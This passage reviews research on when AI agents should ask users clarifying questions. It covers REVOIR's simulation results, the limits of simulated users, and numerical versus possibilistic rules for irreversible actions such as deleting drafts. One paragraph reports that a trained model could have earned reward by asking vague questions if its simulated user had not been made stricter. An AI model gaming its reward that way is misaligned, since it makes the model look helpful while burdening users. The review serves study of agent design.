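Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on factual questions that could be read in several ways. The agent had to answer the reading that a simulated user had in mind, and another language model graded the answer. When the first answer was final, REVOIR gave better answers than prompted agents that reasoned in words before deciding whether to ask. Two variants that asked questions to reduce uncertainty gave answers nearly as good, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

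Reducing uncertainty is a poor reason to ask a question if the answer doesn't affect what the agent does, as with "Should I change anything at all?" in the folder example.

In another version of the test, the user could correct the answer. With a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total than when its first answer was final, while all the other methods needed more. In effect, REVOIR took into account that the user would often point out mistakes anyway.

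Ordinary reasoning models did not make this adjustment. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, which control how much text the model generates before it responds. Above the "low" level, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. They found similar trends in other reasoning models. They attribute this to the models using the extra effort to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether they have understood the request. Designers therefore can't assume that a model that thinks for longer will ask when it should.

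The second test was closer to the work of a household assistant. In a text simulation with more than 230 objects, the agent had to cook meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. After seeing examples of some users, REVOIR satisfied 56 per cent of new users' preferences and 59 per cent of the preferences of users it had already seen. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions.

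REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked, by about six percentage points, but only when it had the example users. Without them, it satisfied 50 to 52 per cent of preferences, about the same as the agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. The examples therefore seem to explain the higher satisfaction, while the decision rule explains the smaller number of questions. Answering so many fewer questions without a noticeable loss in satisfaction is still a large benefit to the user.

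### What the simulations leave out

Simulated users answered the agents' questions in all four of these studies. Most of them answer the hundredth question as carefully as the first, whereas the testers in the permission study became much less reliable after 50 prompts. An agent that performs well with tireless users may ask more questions than real people would tolerate. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with an inattentive simulated user and found it robust. People agreed with the simulator's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name tests with real users as an important next step.

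A simulated user's helpfulness can also change what an agent learns. Deng and colleagues had to make their simulated user stricter during training, so that it revealed information only when asked a specific, relevant question. Otherwise, the model could have earned its reward by asking vague questions that a real customer might not know how to answer.

The researchers also set the penalties for asking questions themselves. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, however many came before it, and concede that nobody yet knows how to model mental effort accurately. In the question-answering test, REVOIR's penalty depends on the number of words, and messages within a set length carry none. In the household test, the penalty was only 0.0005 per question on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1, so twenty questions lowered the score as much as losing one percentage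 point of satisfaction. With a penalty this small, the experiment shows that REVOIR can avoid useless questions, but it provides little evidence of how REVOIR would behave with a user who hates interruptions.

Few of the tasks involved serious harm that couldn't be undone. A wrong guess about an animal or a flight earned a lower score, and cow's milk in an omelette counted as an unmet preference. Even the medical task rewarded correct diagnoses without penalizing harmful ones. The argument for worst-case caution is strongest when the agent might destroy the only copy of something, and these experiments barely test such situations.

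### Probabilities from a language model

All of these systems rely on numerical probabilities or scores from a language model. The main argument for using numbers is that they allow trade-offs that ranks don't. With numbers, an assistant can compare the gains from two questions, add up the burden of many small interruptions, and still assign some value to a question that has one unhelpful answer.

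The argument against this approach is that its probabilities may be wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that they may lack trustworthy starting probabilities for what a user wants, or a robust estimate of how likely she would be to say a given thing. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, but they note that these values often change with irrelevant features such as typos or length. REVOIR therefore has the model propose a few hypotheses about what the user wants, five in the question-answering test, and rate in words how well each fits the conversation. A wish that isn't on this list doesn't affect the decision.

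Errors of this kind do the most damage when a rare mistake would be very harmful. Suppose that deleting the drafts is worth 1 if the user wants them deleted and −9 if they were her only copies and she wanted them kept. Asking first is worth 0.9. If p is the probability that she wanted to keep them, deleting at once is worth 1 − 10p, so the assistant should ask if p is above 1 per cent. It would delete the drafts if it estimated p at 0.5 per cent, and ask if it estimated p at 2 per cent. Nothing in the experiments suggests that a language model can reliably tell these two probabilities apart for a single user and a single folder.

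Degrees of possibility are coarser than probabilities, but someone still has to supply them. Suppose N is ruled out, D has possibility 1, and asking one question limits satisfaction to 0.8. If K has possibility 0.4, deleting scores 0.6 and asking first scores 0.8, so the assistant asks. If K has possibility 0.2, both score 0.8 at worst, and comparing their second-worst results favours deleting without asking. So if a language model puts K one level too low, the user loses her drafts, just as she would if it set a probability too low. The ordinal rule is safer only if its levels are easier to judge than percentages, which is plausible but needs evidence.

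A designer can combine the two approaches by using numerical estimates to choose questions and a stricter rule to decide whether to allow irreversible actions. The robot similarly used probabilities only to decide the order of its questions about carpets and doors.

None of the 2026 experiments tests the possibilistic rule. REVOIR's results support weighing questions against corrections when mistakes do little harm, but they don't show how pessimistic utility would have done on the same tasks. A fair comparison would give both agents the same language model and users, and include some irreversible actions.
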